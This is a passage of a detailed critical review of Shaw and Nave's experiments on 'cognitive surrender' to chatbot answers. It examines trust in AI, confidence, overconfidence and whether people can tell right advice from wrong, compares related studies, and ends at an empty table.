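"Correct override" would be a better label for what Farid did. Shaw and Nave found that payment and feedback increased the share of trials on which people rejected a wrong answer and solved the puzzle themselves by about 19 points. They report this as an increase in offloading, which sounds as though people delegated more of their thinking, or did so more cleverly.

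### Whether the behaviour needs a third system

Shaw and Nave's main argument for System 3 is that the older theories assume all thinking takes place in the brain. As a result, they argue, those theories don't explain how people decide from moment to moment whether to hand their reasoning to a machine, trust it or override it. They also argue that an AI, unlike a passive tool, responds to what people tell it and can suggest options for them to deliberate about or make them doubt a first intuition.

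On the Capitol Forum call, the host, Teddy Downey, asked whether people could get the same help from another person. Nave replied that a chatbot is very easy to use, always available and never tired, and that he would choose a human with those qualities if he could find one. Shaw added that a doctor or lawyer has expertise in one field, while people can ask an AI about almost anything.

These are good reasons to expect people to consult AI more often than they consult experts, but they don't show that people's minds do anything new with the advice. A chatbot is something a person consults, not a way of thinking like Systems 1 and 2. The person still has to open it, read the reply and decide whether to accept it, and those two systems may be enough to explain how people do that.

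In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013), Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich, two leading dual-process theorists, set out a version of the theory that could explain cognitive surrender. In their account, fast, autonomous processes supply a default response, which stands unless slower reasoning intervenes. Accepting a chatbot's fluent answer could be such a default. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students who use generative AI, offers a similar explanation. It proposes that repeated use trains a new System 1 habit, in which meeting a problem prompts the student to hand it to the AI, and that trust makes this habit form faster. This is also a hypothesis, but it requires only the two familiar systems and automation bias.

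Study 1 can't show whether people treat AI advice differently from other advice, because it compares having a chatbot with having no help. Researchers could test this by giving another group the same answers and explanations but saying they came from a stranger. If people also followed the stranger's "10 cents" about 80% of the time, ordinary advice-taking would explain the result. If they followed it much less often, Shaw and Nave would have a stronger case that AI changes how people respond to advice, although that difference could be explained without a third system.

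Shaw and Nave respond to the suggestion that people were just using a System 1 rule of thumb, such as "the AI is usually right". They argue that Study 3 helps separate this explanation from cognitive surrender. If people defer because they think the AI is accurate, feedback that exposes its errors should weaken their deference. In the group with payment and feedback, people still followed about 58% of the wrong answers, and Shaw and Nave conclude that surrender had weakened but persisted.

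This reply is not very convincing. The follow rate fell from 80% to 58%, a large drop in the direction the rule-of-thumb explanation predicts. Participants also had few chances to learn. The chatbot was wrong on about three of their puzzles, and if they opened it about half the time, they saw only one or two wrong answers on average. The feedback showed whether their own answer was correct, so they had to work out whether the chatbot was to blame. Habits can also persist after they stop being useful, so a System 1 habit would also produce some continued deference.

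### What would show how people were thinking

Nave said on the call that teachers can see how students' work has changed, but that what goes on in the students' minds is a "black box". He gave this as a reason for doing laboratory studies. The main results of these experiments have the same limitation, because they show what the chatbot answered, whether people opened it and what number they typed, but not what people were thinking in between.

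Records of the chats and of the time people took would help to tell Carla, Daniel and Ella apart:

| | Before the first message | Message to the chatbot | Between the reply and the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla, who checks and is convinced | Could be short or long | The puzzle, perhaps with a follow-up question | Long enough to work through the explanation |
| Daniel, who wants confirmation | Long enough to read the puzzle | Perhaps "Is it 10 cents?" | Short |
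| Ella, who never thinks about it | Very short | The whole puzzle, pasted in | Short |

The total time per puzzle would be much less useful, because it includes typing the question and waiting for the reply. Even the separate times would leave some cases unclear, because Daniel might paste in the puzzle without mentioning his guess, and Ella might stop to check her phone.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* examined how long students spent on problems, using 3.2 million interactions from the maths platform ALEKS. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems, which they could copy into a chatbot, fell relative to graph problems, which they couldn't easily copy. The relative drop was about 27% in college algebra and 31% in high-school maths. On a separate placement test, the same kind of gap appeared only when students were unsupervised, which makes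 chatbot use a likely explanation.

The paper describes this pattern as surrender across a whole population. But its data don't directly show who used AI, and a student who studies a chatbot's solution may also finish faster than one who works alone. The shorter times are good evidence that students did less of the work themselves, but weaker evidence that they accepted the answers without scrutiny.

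Researchers could also ask a surprise memory question after each puzzle. This would help to identify people like Ella, because someone who never read the puzzle would struggle to say what it was about. Asking people where their answer came from would test another part of the definition, that they adopt the AI's answer *as their own*. Shaw and Nave suggest that people may come to believe the AI's reasoning is theirs, but the experiments didn't measure this, and Cash and colleagues list it as an open question.

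Shaw and Nave may already have some of the evidence they need to estimate how much of the 73.2% was surrender. The chat window was part of the survey, so the software could have saved every message, and they probably have the unreported response times too. The main text doesn't analyze what people typed or refer readers to the web appendix for such an analysis. Even a count of how many people pasted in the whole puzzle, suggested an answer of their own or asked a follow-up question would help narrow the estimate.

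## Trust in AI and who followed wrong answers

Some participants followed the chatbot's wrong answers much more readily than others. Shaw and Nave examined whether this was related to trust in AI, need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking) and fluid intelligence (the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems). Trust was most consistently related to following the chatbot, but the experiments can't show that trust was the cause.

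### Trust and reliance

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party and reliance as acting on that party's advice. People can rely on something they don't much trust. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they doubted AI because it makes things up, reasons shallowly and is weak at maths. They still relied on it heavily, partly because asking an AI was socially easier than asking a human expert.

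Trust and reliance could still be linked. A group can rely on AI more than its stated trust would suggest, while its most trusting members rely on it most.

In the Wharton experiments, reliance means opening the chat and following its answer, and trust is the score on three questionnaire items. The items come from a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, with statements such as "The system is dependable" and "I am wary of the system". Shaw and Nave don't specify in the paper's main text which three they chose. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) tested a three-item version of the same scale. People rate from 1 to 7 how confident they are in the AI assistant, how reliable they find it and how much they can trust it. Shaw and Nave may have used something similar.

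If they did, a high score mostly means a person expects AI to perform well. That expectation could be right about chatbots in general but wrong about the one in the experiment.

### How much more trusting people followed the chatbot

The table gives odds ratios for an increase of one standard deviation in each trait. "Unclear" marks results that did not reach statistical significance.

| Outcome | Trust in AI | Need for cognition | Fluid intelligence |
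|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: opened the chat | 1.64 | 0.65 | 0.70 (unclear) |
| Study 1: followed a wrong answer after opening it | 3.47 | 0.74 (unclear) | 0.23 |
| Study 1: solved an AI-Faulty puzzle | 0.36 | 1.86 | 1.96 |
| Study 2: followed an answer, right or wrong | 2.5 | 0.8 (unclear) | 1.1 (unclear) |
| Pooled data: surrender over offloading | 4.36 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Pooled data: gap between AI-Accurate and AI-Faulty trials | 2.81 | 0.83 | 0.69 |

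The Study 2 figures were converted from the coefficients in the paper. In the surrender and offloading row, "surrender" means following a wrong answer and "offloading" means overriding it with the correct one.

More trusting people were both more likely to open the chat and more likely to follow a wrong answer once they had. To see how these add up, take someone with average trust who opens the chat on 53% of AI-Faulty trials and follows its answer on 80% of those, as participants did on average in Study 1. Applying the odds ratios to that person gives these rough figures, which are not in the paper:

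| | Trust one standard deviation below average | Average trust | One standard deviation above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the chat | 41% | 53% | 65% |
| Follows the wrong answer after opening it | 53% | 80% | 93% |
| Does both, as a share of all AI-Faulty trials | 22% | 42% | 60% |

The real differences between groups were probably somewhat smaller, because the model's odds ratios are usually further from 1 than raw ones. The odds ratio of 3.47 is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1.79 to 6.73. At 1.79, the follow rates would be 69% and 88% instead of 53% and 93%.

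Wharton Executive Education warns managers that AI is most dangerous where its most enthusiastic users rarely challenge its answers. The Study 1 results fit this pattern. In Study 2, trust in AI predicted whether participants followed it about equally well with and without the time limit. The main text has no separate trust results for Study 3, but the pooled data include that study's participants.

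### Trust also goes with larger gains when the AI is right

In the pooled data, the odds of solving a puzzle were about 16 times higher on AI-Accurate trials than on AI-Faulty ones. The odds ratio of 2.81 means that this contrast grew by that factor with each standard deviation of trust. If it was 16 for someone with average trust, it would be about 45 for someone one standard deviation above average and about 6 for someone one standard deviation below.

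A larger contrast in accuracy between the two kinds of puzzle can come from doing better when the chatbot is right, as well as from being more vulnerable when it is wrong. Suppose Grace and Hassan would each solve half of the puzzles alone. Grace copies every answer from the chatbot, so she gets all the AI-Accurate puzzles right and all the AI-Faulty ones wrong. Hassan never opens the chat and gets half of each kind right. Grace's contrast is 100 percentage points and Hassan's is zero, but they finish with the same score if there are equal numbers of each kind.

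A trust score therefore doesn't show how well someone uses AI. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of generative AI, makes the same point, arguing that good judgment depends on whether people's trust changes with evidence about the system's performance and whether their actions suit the risk of the task.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) ran a similar experiment in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot gave the right answer to three of them and a wrong answer to the other three, and people were free to check elsewhere. Each additional standard deviation of trust raised the odds of a correct answer by about 70% when the chatbot was right and lowered them by about 30% when it was wrong. Across all six questions, trust made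 no detectable difference to accuracy.

In Study 1, people saw the chatbot's answer only if they chose to open the chat, so the follow rates leave out everyone who was wary enough to keep it closed. Yazan and colleagues showed everyone the answer from the start and still found that more trusting people agreed with wrong answers more often. The odds of agreeing were about twice as high for each standard deviation increase in trust.

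A browser extension also recorded which websites participants visited. Those who trusted AI more were much less likely to check the chatbot's answers on other sites. Visiting ordinary websites did not predict higher accuracy in this experiment, so the checks they skipped might not have helped them much. Consulting another AI source did predict higher accuracy.

Participants' judgments about particular questions mattered more than their general trust in AI. When they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, they were much less likely to agree with its answer. They were also more accurate when the chatbot was wrong and less accurate when it was right, which suggests that they weren't very good at telling which questions it would get wrong.

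### Need for cognition, intelligence and AI literacy

In Study 1, people with a higher need for cognition opened the chat less often and solved more AI-Faulty puzzles. But when they did open it, they were not reliably less likely to follow a wrong answer. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.36 to 1.51, so they could have been anywhere from much less likely to somewhat more likely to follow one. They may have scored better because they opened the chat less often, or because they were better at these puzzles with or without a chatbot.

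Study 2 found no reliable link between need for cognition and following the chatbot either. Need for cognition was linked to rejecting wrong answers only in the pooled data. That analysis compared people who followed the chatbot with people who both overrode it and solved the puzzle, and people who were good at the puzzles would be more likely to be in the second group.

In his PsyPost article, Dolan wrote that people with a high need for cognition in Study 1 "successfully recognized and rejected the incorrect outputs more often", but that result was not significant. Wharton Executive Education likewise describes the individual-difference patterns as consistent across the studies.

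*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the idea. In its four experiments, people answered reasoning questions, discussed some of them with an adviser, usually an AI, and then answered again. People with a high need for cognition resisted persuasion best. However, the advisers argued for correct answers as well as wrong ones, so resisting them was not always an advantage.

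Fluid intelligence was more strongly related to rejecting wrong answers in Study 1. By the same rough method as before, a person one standard deviation above average would follow a wrong answer about 48% of the time, compared with 80% for an average person. In Study 2, fluid intelligence did not predict whether people followed wrong answers.

These results may not conflict, because the Study 2 analysis counted the chatbot's right and wrong answers together. A good reasoner who accepts more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones could follow the chatbot as often overall as a weaker one. Trust would still be linked to following the chatbot in that analysis if trusting people follow both kinds of answer more.

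In Study 2, people who used the chatbot often scored about the same on the 13-question intelligence test as those who rarely used it, averaging 6.12 and 6.16 respectively.

Study 1 also measured the need for closure, a dislike of leaving questions open. It did not predict chat use or accuracy, but each standard deviation increase roughly doubled the odds of following the chatbot. This result was only just significant (p = 0.036) and was one of many that Shaw and Nave tested, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

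Knowing more about AI might protect people too, but the evidence is mixed. Yazan and colleagues asked participants how familiar they were with seven AI-related topics. Those who reported more familiarity did better when the chatbot was wrong, with about 1.5 times the odds of a correct answer for each standard deviation of familiarity, and did not do detectably worse when it was right. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), however, people with higher AI literacy relied on AI more, as did those who trusted its competence. Reliance in that study meant changing a decision after talking to an AI, so more reliance was not necessarily a mistake.

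### People who used the chatbot often

Study 2 had 315 AI-Users, who opened the chat on at least two puzzles, and 170 Independents, who opened it once or never. The table shows the share of puzzles each group solved while the chatbot was available. The averages for AI-Users were calculated for this report from the published figures, giving AI-Accurate and AI-Faulty trials equal weight.

| | AI-Users, AI-Accurate | AI-Users, AI-Faulty | AI-Users, average | Independents, average |
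|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.0% | 20.4% | 50.2% | 51.5% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 71.3% | 12.1% | 41.7% | 34.0% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 77.2% | 26.8% | 52.0% | 44.7% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 84.8% | 40.6% | 62.7% | 64.6% |

AI-Users did far worse than Independents when the chatbot was wrong, but they did about as well or better on average. Under the time limit they were almost eight points ahead, even though half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

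Shaw and Nave also plotted each person's accuracy against the share of puzzles on which they used the chatbot. People who used it more were more accurate on AI-Accurate trials and less accurate on AI-Faulty ones. Shaw and Nave call this a "dose–response relationship", a term from medicine for an effect that grows with the dose. Researchers assign the doses in a drug trial, but these participants chose how often to use the chatbot, so heavy users may have differed from light users in other ways.

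The curve would also look much the same if everyone responded to the chatbot's answers in the same way. In Study 1, people without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those who opened the chat solved about 93% when the chatbot was right and perhaps 15% when it was wrong. Someone who opened it on half of the puzzles would therefore be expected to solve about 70% of the AI-Accurate puzzles and 30% of the AI-Faulty ones. So the curve is not separate evidence that heavy users examine answers less carefully.

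#### An error in comparing the groups

AI-Users in Study 2 had an average trust score of 4.44, and Independents averaged 3.45. Shaw and Nave report a t statistic of 14.98 for this difference, with 2,269 degrees of freedom. The t statistic is the difference divided by its standard error, and a value above about 2 usually counts as significant. Degrees of freedom reflect the number of independent observations, so a comparison of 485 people can have at most 483.

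The most likely explanation is that the analysis counted each person's trust score once for every puzzle. With seven puzzles per person, the data would have 3,395 rows, enough to produce a figure like 2,269. The standard errors also support this explanation. If they came from 315 people, the AI-Users' intelligence scores would have an implausibly small standard deviation of about 0.7 questions on a 13-question test.

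Counting everyone seven times leaves the averages about the same but makes them look more precise than they are. It would inflate the t statistic by a factor of about 2.6, the square root of seven. Dividing by that brings the statistic for trust down to about 5.7, which is still strong evidence of a difference. For need for cognition, it falls from 6.2 to about 2.3, which is borderline. Another test in the paper found that need for cognition did not significantly predict being an AI-User (p = 0.10).

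### Whether trust makes people vulnerable

The headline of Dolan's article, published on 30 April 2026, makes the causal claim that high trust in AI "leaves individuals vulnerable" to cognitive surrender. In the article itself, Dolan writes more cautiously that people with higher trust were more likely to accept faulty suggestions, but calls the measure "general trust in technology" when the questionnaire was about AI.

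In their abstract, Shaw and Nave also say only that people with higher trust "showed greater surrender". But elsewhere they write that trust "increased" surrender and "amplified vulnerability". The headline is stronger than the evidence supports, but not much stronger than some of the paper's wording.

Shaw and Nave randomly assigned whether the chatbot was right or wrong, but they couldn't assign how much people trusted AI. People who use chatbots every day might trust AI more and also be in the habit of accepting its answers. Yazan and colleagues found that frequent users trusted AI more (a correlation of 0.33). Low intelligence and a dislike of thinking are less likely to explain the link between trust and following wrong answers, because the correlations among the traits in Study 1 were all below 0.2 in size.

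The timing of the questionnaire is a more serious problem. Suppose Iris and Jonas start the session with the same trust in AI. Iris notices that the chatbot has given a wrong answer, overrides it and later gives AI a low trust rating. Jonas doesn't notice the error, accepts the answer and later gives a higher rating. Jonas, who followed the wrong answer, has the higher trust score, even though trust did not influence what either of them did.

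Trust scores can vary that much. McGrath and colleagues asked people to imagine an AI assistant that had helped them choose a phone plan. Average trust on the three-item scale was 2.66 out of 7 when the plan had turned out badly and 5.22 when it had turned out well.

However, many participants in Study 1 may not have noticed that the chatbot was making mistakes, since nobody told them which answers were wrong. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people without feedback relied on an assistant that was always wrong (48% of the time) at least as often as on one that was always right (38%). The correlation could still arise if only the people who caught the errors lowered their ratings, because those same people overrode the chatbot.

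People who never opened the chat reported less trust in AI than people who did. They saw no wrong answers, so the chatbot's mistakes can't have lowered their trust. They probably trusted AI less before the study began, although good experiences with the chatbot could also have raised the scores of people who used it.

Asking about trust before people make a decision would help. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a design that compares the trust people report after one problem with their reliance on the AI in the next. It also notes that earlier studies found no link between reliance and people's general tendency to trust, so trust in the particular system may matter more.

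Shaw and Nave could answer part of the question with their existing Study 1 data. The Brain-Only group filled in the same trust questionnaire without having used the chatbot. Because people were randomly assigned to that group, its average score shows roughly what the chatbot group's trust would have been without the session. Comparing the two groups' averages would show whether the session raised or lowered trust overall. Shaw and Nave could also check whether people in the Brain-Only group who trusted AI more solved fewer puzzles. If they did, some of the link between trust and low accuracy on AI-Faulty trials would not come from the chatbot's advice.

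A new experiment could test the causal claim directly by telling some participants that the chatbot is very reliable and others that it often makes mistakes. If the first group followed more wrong answers, the difference would be due to the expectations they were given.

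## Confidence with and without the chatbot

Confidence, as Shaw and Nave measured it, is how sure people were of the answers they had typed, not how much they trusted the AI. In many dual-process theories, doubt about a first answer is one reason people deliberate. A chatbot that makes people surer of a wrong answer could therefore make them less likely to fix it.

### One rating for all seven puzzles

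Shaw and Nave report that the single confidence rating in Study 1 averaged 77.0 out of 100 for people with the chatbot and 65.3 for the Brain-Only group. The difference is 11.7 points, with a range of about 7 to 17 based on the published standard errors. This is a medium-sized effect, a little over half a standard deviation. Because Shaw and Nave assigned people to the two groups at random, access to the chatbot very likely caused the difference.

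The study compared people who had access to the chatbot with people who didn't, though the paper's abstract attributes the rise in confidence to "engaging" the AI. The group with access included people who rarely or never opened the chat. The main text doesn't report whether people who opened it more often felt more confident.

Because the AI-Faulty puzzles were chosen at random, some people got more of them than others. Shaw and Nave checked whether these people were less confident at the end. Each extra AI-Faulty puzzle was associated with a 1.1-point drop in confidence, which was not statistically significant.

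A result like that can mean that the sample was too small to detect a real drop, so we need to estimate how large a drop to expect. Each extra AI-Faulty puzzle replaces an AI-Accurate one. People solved 31.5% of AI-Faulty puzzles and 71.0% of AI-Accurate ones, so each swap lowered their accuracy by 39.5 points on one puzzle out of seven, or about 5.6 points overall. If confidence had followed accuracy, it would have fallen by the same amount. The confidence interval for the actual drop goes no higher than 2.9 points, so people's ratings reflected at most about half of the loss of accuracy, and possibly none of it.

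### A rating for each answer

In Study 3, participants rated their confidence after every answer, before any feedback. Confidence averaged 82.2 on puzzles with the chatbot available and 77.5 on the one puzzle each person did without it. The 4.7-point gap is much smaller than the one in Study 1 and harder to interpret. Some people may have felt less sure than usual on the solo puzzle because the chat window had disappeared, in which case part of the gap comes from lower confidence on that puzzle rather than higher confidence on the others.

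The more important comparison is between AI-Accurate and AI-Faulty trials. Shaw and Nave found no significant difference in confidence between them, although accuracy differed by 37 percentage points. Their coefficient for confidence, 0.01, seems to be in standard deviations, and one standard deviation of these ratings is about 25 points. The difference would then be about a quarter of a point, give or take two points, which is precise enough to take seriously.

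Both figures include puzzles on which people never opened the chat and so didn't see the chatbot's answer. If people opened it about half the time, the difference in confidence on the puzzles where they did could be as large as four or five points. But the difference in accuracy on those puzzles would also be about double the overall figure, so confidence would still have reflected almost none of it.

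Confidence ratings did predict accuracy somewhat. In trials with the chatbot available, the odds of a correct answer were 22% higher for each additional 10 points of confidence (an odds ratio of 1.22), after allowing for whether the chatbot was right. If answers rated 60 were correct half the time, answers rated 100 would be correct 69% of the time (odds of about 2.2 to 1), so people who were completely sure would still be wrong on about three in ten.

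People were more confident when their answers were correct, but not when the chatbot's advice was correct. To see how both could be true, imagine that Karin works out one puzzle correctly herself and rates her confidence at 95. She copies the chatbot's answers to two others, one right and one wrong, and rates both 80. On average, she is more confident in her correct answers than in her wrong one, even though she is equally confident in the chatbot's right and wrong answers. Other patterns could also fit the results, because the main text doesn't give separate confidence ratings for answers that people copied, overrode or worked out alone. Some of the link between confidence and correct answers could also come from good solvers being more confident throughout.

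### How overconfident people were

Overconfidence is average confidence minus average accuracy. Shaw and Nave publish the figures needed to calculate it but don't do the calculation. The averages below weight AI-Accurate and AI-Faulty trials equally, and the last two rows assume that confidence was about 82 on both kinds of trial.

| | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, no chatbot | 65.3 | 45.8 | 19.5 |
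| Study 1, chatbot available | 77.0 | 51.3 | 25.7 |
| Study 3, solo puzzle | 77.5 | 52.7 | 24.8 |
| Study 3, chatbot available | 82.2 | 56.1 | 26.1 |
| Study 3, AI-Accurate trials | about 82 | 74.4 | about 8 |
| Study 3, AI-Faulty trials | about 82 | 37.7 | about 44 |

People were already overconfident by 20 to 25 points without the chatbot. Having it added about six points in Study 1 and only about one in Study 3, because accuracy rose along with confidence. Even the six-point increase is uncertain, since combining the published standard errors gives a range from about zero to 13. The evidence that the chatbot made people more confident is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it made them more overconfident on average.

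The chatbot made a large difference in the last two rows, but the figure of 44 combines general overconfidence with an inability to tell when the chatbot is wrong. Suppose Leo knows that the chatbot is wrong half the time but can't tell when. He expects to get 56% of the puzzles right, so he rates every answer 56. His confidence is right on average, but it is 18 points too high on AI-Faulty trials and 18 points too low on AI-Accurate ones. The participants had Leo's problem and were also about 26 points too confident overall, which made them 44 points too confident on AI-Faulty trials (26 + 18) and 8 points too confident on AI-Accurate ones (26 − 18).

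Payment and feedback reduced overconfidence by making people more accurate. With the chatbot available, accuracy was 63.3% with payment and feedback and 49.6% without them. Confidence was slightly lower with payment and feedback, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.066). If confidence averaged about 82 in both groups, overconfidence was about 33 points without payment and feedback and 19 points with them.

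#### What a rating of 80 means

All of these calculations treat the slider as a probability. In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment, Koch (2026) describes perfectly calibrated people as being right about 70% of the time when they report 70% confidence across a set of judgments. But someone who feels "pretty sure" may drag a slider to 80 without expecting to be right four times out of five. Some of the 20 to 25 points of overconfidence in people without the chatbot could just be a habit of using the upper half of the scale.

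That is less of a worry when comparing AI-Accurate with AI-Faulty trials, because the same people used the same slider for both. A person's rating of 82 meant about the same thing whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

Another way around the problem is to ask people how many questions they think they got right. Koch describes two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues that compared people's estimated and actual scores on logical reasoning problems from a law school admission test. In the first, people using a language model scored about three points above a comparison baseline but overestimated their own scores by about four points. So people can overestimate their work with AI even when they estimate it in a definite unit, the number of correct answers.

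### Trust, confidence and time

Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more followed its wrong answers more often. Separately, they found that confidence was higher with access to the chatbot than without it. They don't report whether trusting people gained more confidence than others, or whether anyone's confidence rose between the first puzzle and the last. The results therefore don't show that people who trust AI grow more confident by using it and then trust it more.

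In the PsyPost article, Dolan keeps the two findings apart but attributes one result to the wrong experiment. In describing Study 1, Dolan writes that the chatbot inflated confidence "even when the advice was completely wrong". Study 1 couldn't show that, because each person gave a single confidence rating that covered both right and wrong advice. The evidence for the claim comes from Study 3.

Shaw and Nave make a similar slip when they write that confidence in Study 3 mirrored the patterns in Studies 1 and 2. Study 2 had only one overall confidence rating per person and no group without the chatbot, so it can't be used to compare confidence with and without the chatbot. The main text gives no confidence figures for Study 2.

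The researchers probably have the data to test both parts of this explanation. The ratings from Study 3 could show whether confidence rose during the session. Study 1 could show whether the gap between the chatbot group and the Brain-Only group was wider among trusting people, though participants filled in the trust questionnaire only after the puzzles, which would make the result harder to interpret.

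Other research gives some reason to doubt that trust in AI and confidence in oneself rise together. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), 200 people planned four events, such as a camping trip and a dinner party, with optional advice from an AI. People who were more confident in the AI asked for advice more often, while those more confident in themselves asked less often. Koch also cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues, in which people who trusted AI more put less effort into critical thinking, and people with more confidence in their own abilities did more to evaluate the AI's output.

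These are measures of confidence in one's own ability, though, and Shaw and Nave asked about confidence in answers. Someone who thinks they are hopeless at maths could still be very sure of an answer because it came from a chatbot.

### Film questions that the AI got wrong

Marcoccia and colleagues found a much larger rise in confidence. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They expected online text to contain little about such details, so a language model would tend to make up an answer.

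Only their Study 2, with 812 people, measured confidence. Half of the participants could ask for AI advice on each question. If they did, they saw one of three answers that the model Step 3.5 Flash had given earlier. Some participants also gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and lost nothing for saying "I don't know". Everyone rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each question. The overconfidence column below is the published average confidence minus the published average accuracy.

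| | Confidence | Correct | Overconfidence | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stakes, no AI | 29.6 | 27.6% | 2 | 17% |
| No stakes, AI available | 75.9 | 10.0% | 66 | 1% |
| Stakes, no AI | 37.7 | 33.4% | 4 | 21% |
| Stakes, AI available | 73.5 | 17.3% | 56 | 2% |

Without AI, people's accuracy and confidence were both low, and on average the two were within a few points of each other. Shaw and Nave's participants, by contrast, were overconfident by about 20 points even without AI. The difference in questions probably explains much of this gap. A CRT puzzle has a wrong answer that feels right, so people who get it wrong are often already confident. Few people have a strong hunch about the turtle in *Momo*, so the AI had far more room to raise their confidence.

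People also used the AI more than in the Wharton experiments. Without stakes, they asked for advice on an average of 5.4 of the six questions, compared with about half of the puzzles in the Wharton experiments. Many seem to have copied the AI's replies. By the paper's own answer key, one of the 18 stored replies was acceptable (a green turtle) and another was partly acceptable (a football team in white, with the wrong trim). Someone who copied every reply would therefore score between 6% and 11%, and the actual score was 10%.

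At most a small part of the rise in confidence came from people switching from "I don't know", with a very low confidence rating, to an actual answer. Even if everyone who said "I don't know" had given a rating of 0, the average for actual answers would be about 36 without AI and 77 with it.

The Next Web listed a drop in "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% next to a rise in confidence from 30% to 76%, as if the same people had produced both. The drop comes from Study 1b, which had 310 participants and no confidence ratings. The confidence figures come from Study 2, where "I don't know" answers fell from 17% to 1%. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking for a confidence rating encouraged people to guess, which would explain the lower starting point in Study 2.

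Their experiments show how much confidence can rise when the advice is nearly always bad. They included too little good advice to show whether people would have been more confident in it. Study 3 of the Wharton paper is better evidence on that question.

### Why access to a chatbot might raise confidence

The simplest explanation is that people expected the chatbot to be right. Nobody had told them that its answers were rigged. Someone who believes that a chatbot gets nine in ten such puzzles right, and who copies its answer, has a reason to rate their confidence in that answer at 90. This would also explain why confidence was the same on AI-Accurate and AI-Faulty trials, since people would expect the same accuracy on both.

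Seeing an AI's advice may increase people's confidence in the AI's information even when the advice is flawed. In a second experiment, Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned 300 people to plan events with or without AI advice, and secretly removed important steps from the advice. People who received it were still more confident in the AI's information than people who didn't, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They were also less likely to include the missing steps in their own plans (18%, compared with 25%).

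People may also feel more certain because the AI sounds certain. Koch describes a randomized experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments moved towards the confidence that an AI expressed. The effect continued after the AI was gone, and immediate feedback reduced it but did not remove it. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave its wrong answers confidently, so the same effect could well have contributed to their participants' confidence. They did not test a chatbot that sounded unsure, so they could not measure how much it contributed.

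Fluent wording could have a similar effect even if the AI never mentions how sure it is. Koch also summarises experiments with 301 people by Steyvers and colleagues, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the Wharton chatbot's rationale for 10 cents read as smoothly as the one for 5 cents, it would have reassured people just as much. But in work by von Zahn and colleagues that Koch cites, people judged their own knowledge better when explanations made clear where the AI's reasoning differed from theirs.

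On puzzles with a lure, agreement between the chatbot and a person's first guess may also explain some, but not all, of the rise in confidence. Someone who thinks of 10 cents, asks the chatbot and reads "10 cents" seems to have two sources in agreement, which is normally a good reason to feel surer. If this were the whole explanation, people would be more confident on AI-Faulty trials than on AI-Accurate ones, where the chatbot contradicts the lure, but Study 3 found no such difference. In the film experiments, the AI's made-up details can rarely have matched what people already had in mind, yet confidence rose far more.

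The most worrying explanation is that people mistake the AI's knowledge for their own. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Fisher, Goddu and Keil, which found that searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things. If chatbots have the same effect, the extra confidence should appear in people's ratings of themselves, and perhaps persist after they stop using the chatbot.

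The experiment with 300 people tested both predictions, and the results give this explanation little support. Participants rated their confidence in planning each event before and after writing the plan. People who received advice were no more confident in themselves afterwards, on average, than people who didn't (p = 0.999). Colombatto and colleagues still conclude that advice boosted self-confidence, based on an interaction that was only just significant (p = 0.042), in which the before and after ratings were less closely related among people who had advice. This means that people who started out unsure gained some confidence relative to the group without advice, and people who started out confident lost about as much.

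The advice also had no lasting effect on self-confidence. Everyone planned the last event without AI, and people who had received advice on the previous two events were no more confident in themselves than people who had received none. This differs from what Li and colleagues found, possibly because their AI displayed a confidence level, while the event-planning AI only supplied a list of steps.

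## Whether people could tell right advice from wrong

In Study 1, people who opened the chat followed wrong answers about 80% of the time, but they followed right answers more often still. Discrimination is the size of that difference, or how much more often people follow right advice than wrong advice. Trust calibration is the match between how far people rely on an adviser and how reliable it is. A person can have one without the other. Suppose a chatbot gets five of ten puzzles right:

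- Mona tosses a coin for each answer and ends up following five of the ten.
- Nils follows all five right answers and three of the five wrong ones.

Mona relies on the chatbot about as much as its accuracy warrants, but she is no more likely to follow a right answer than a wrong one. Nils can partly tell right answers from wrong ones, but he follows eight of the chatbot's answers when only five are right.

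*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure trust and reliance, adopts a definition under which people rely on advice appropriately only if they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. By that standard, someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system gets good results but is only complying with it.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that people working with an AI can improve either by following it more or by getting better at spotting its errors. Average accuracy can't show which of these is happening, so to measure whether people can tell right advice from wrong, we need separate follow rates for each. In the paper's experiment, 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photos and technical specifications. People who could see that the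 photos and specifications had led the AI to the same conclusion followed its advice more, whether it was right or wrong, although the AI was right 75% of the time with or without such agreement.

### Follow rates for right and wrong advice

Shaw and Nave report both rates for every group that had the chatbot, counting only the puzzles on which people opened the chat. The last column is the difference between the two rates.

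| | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
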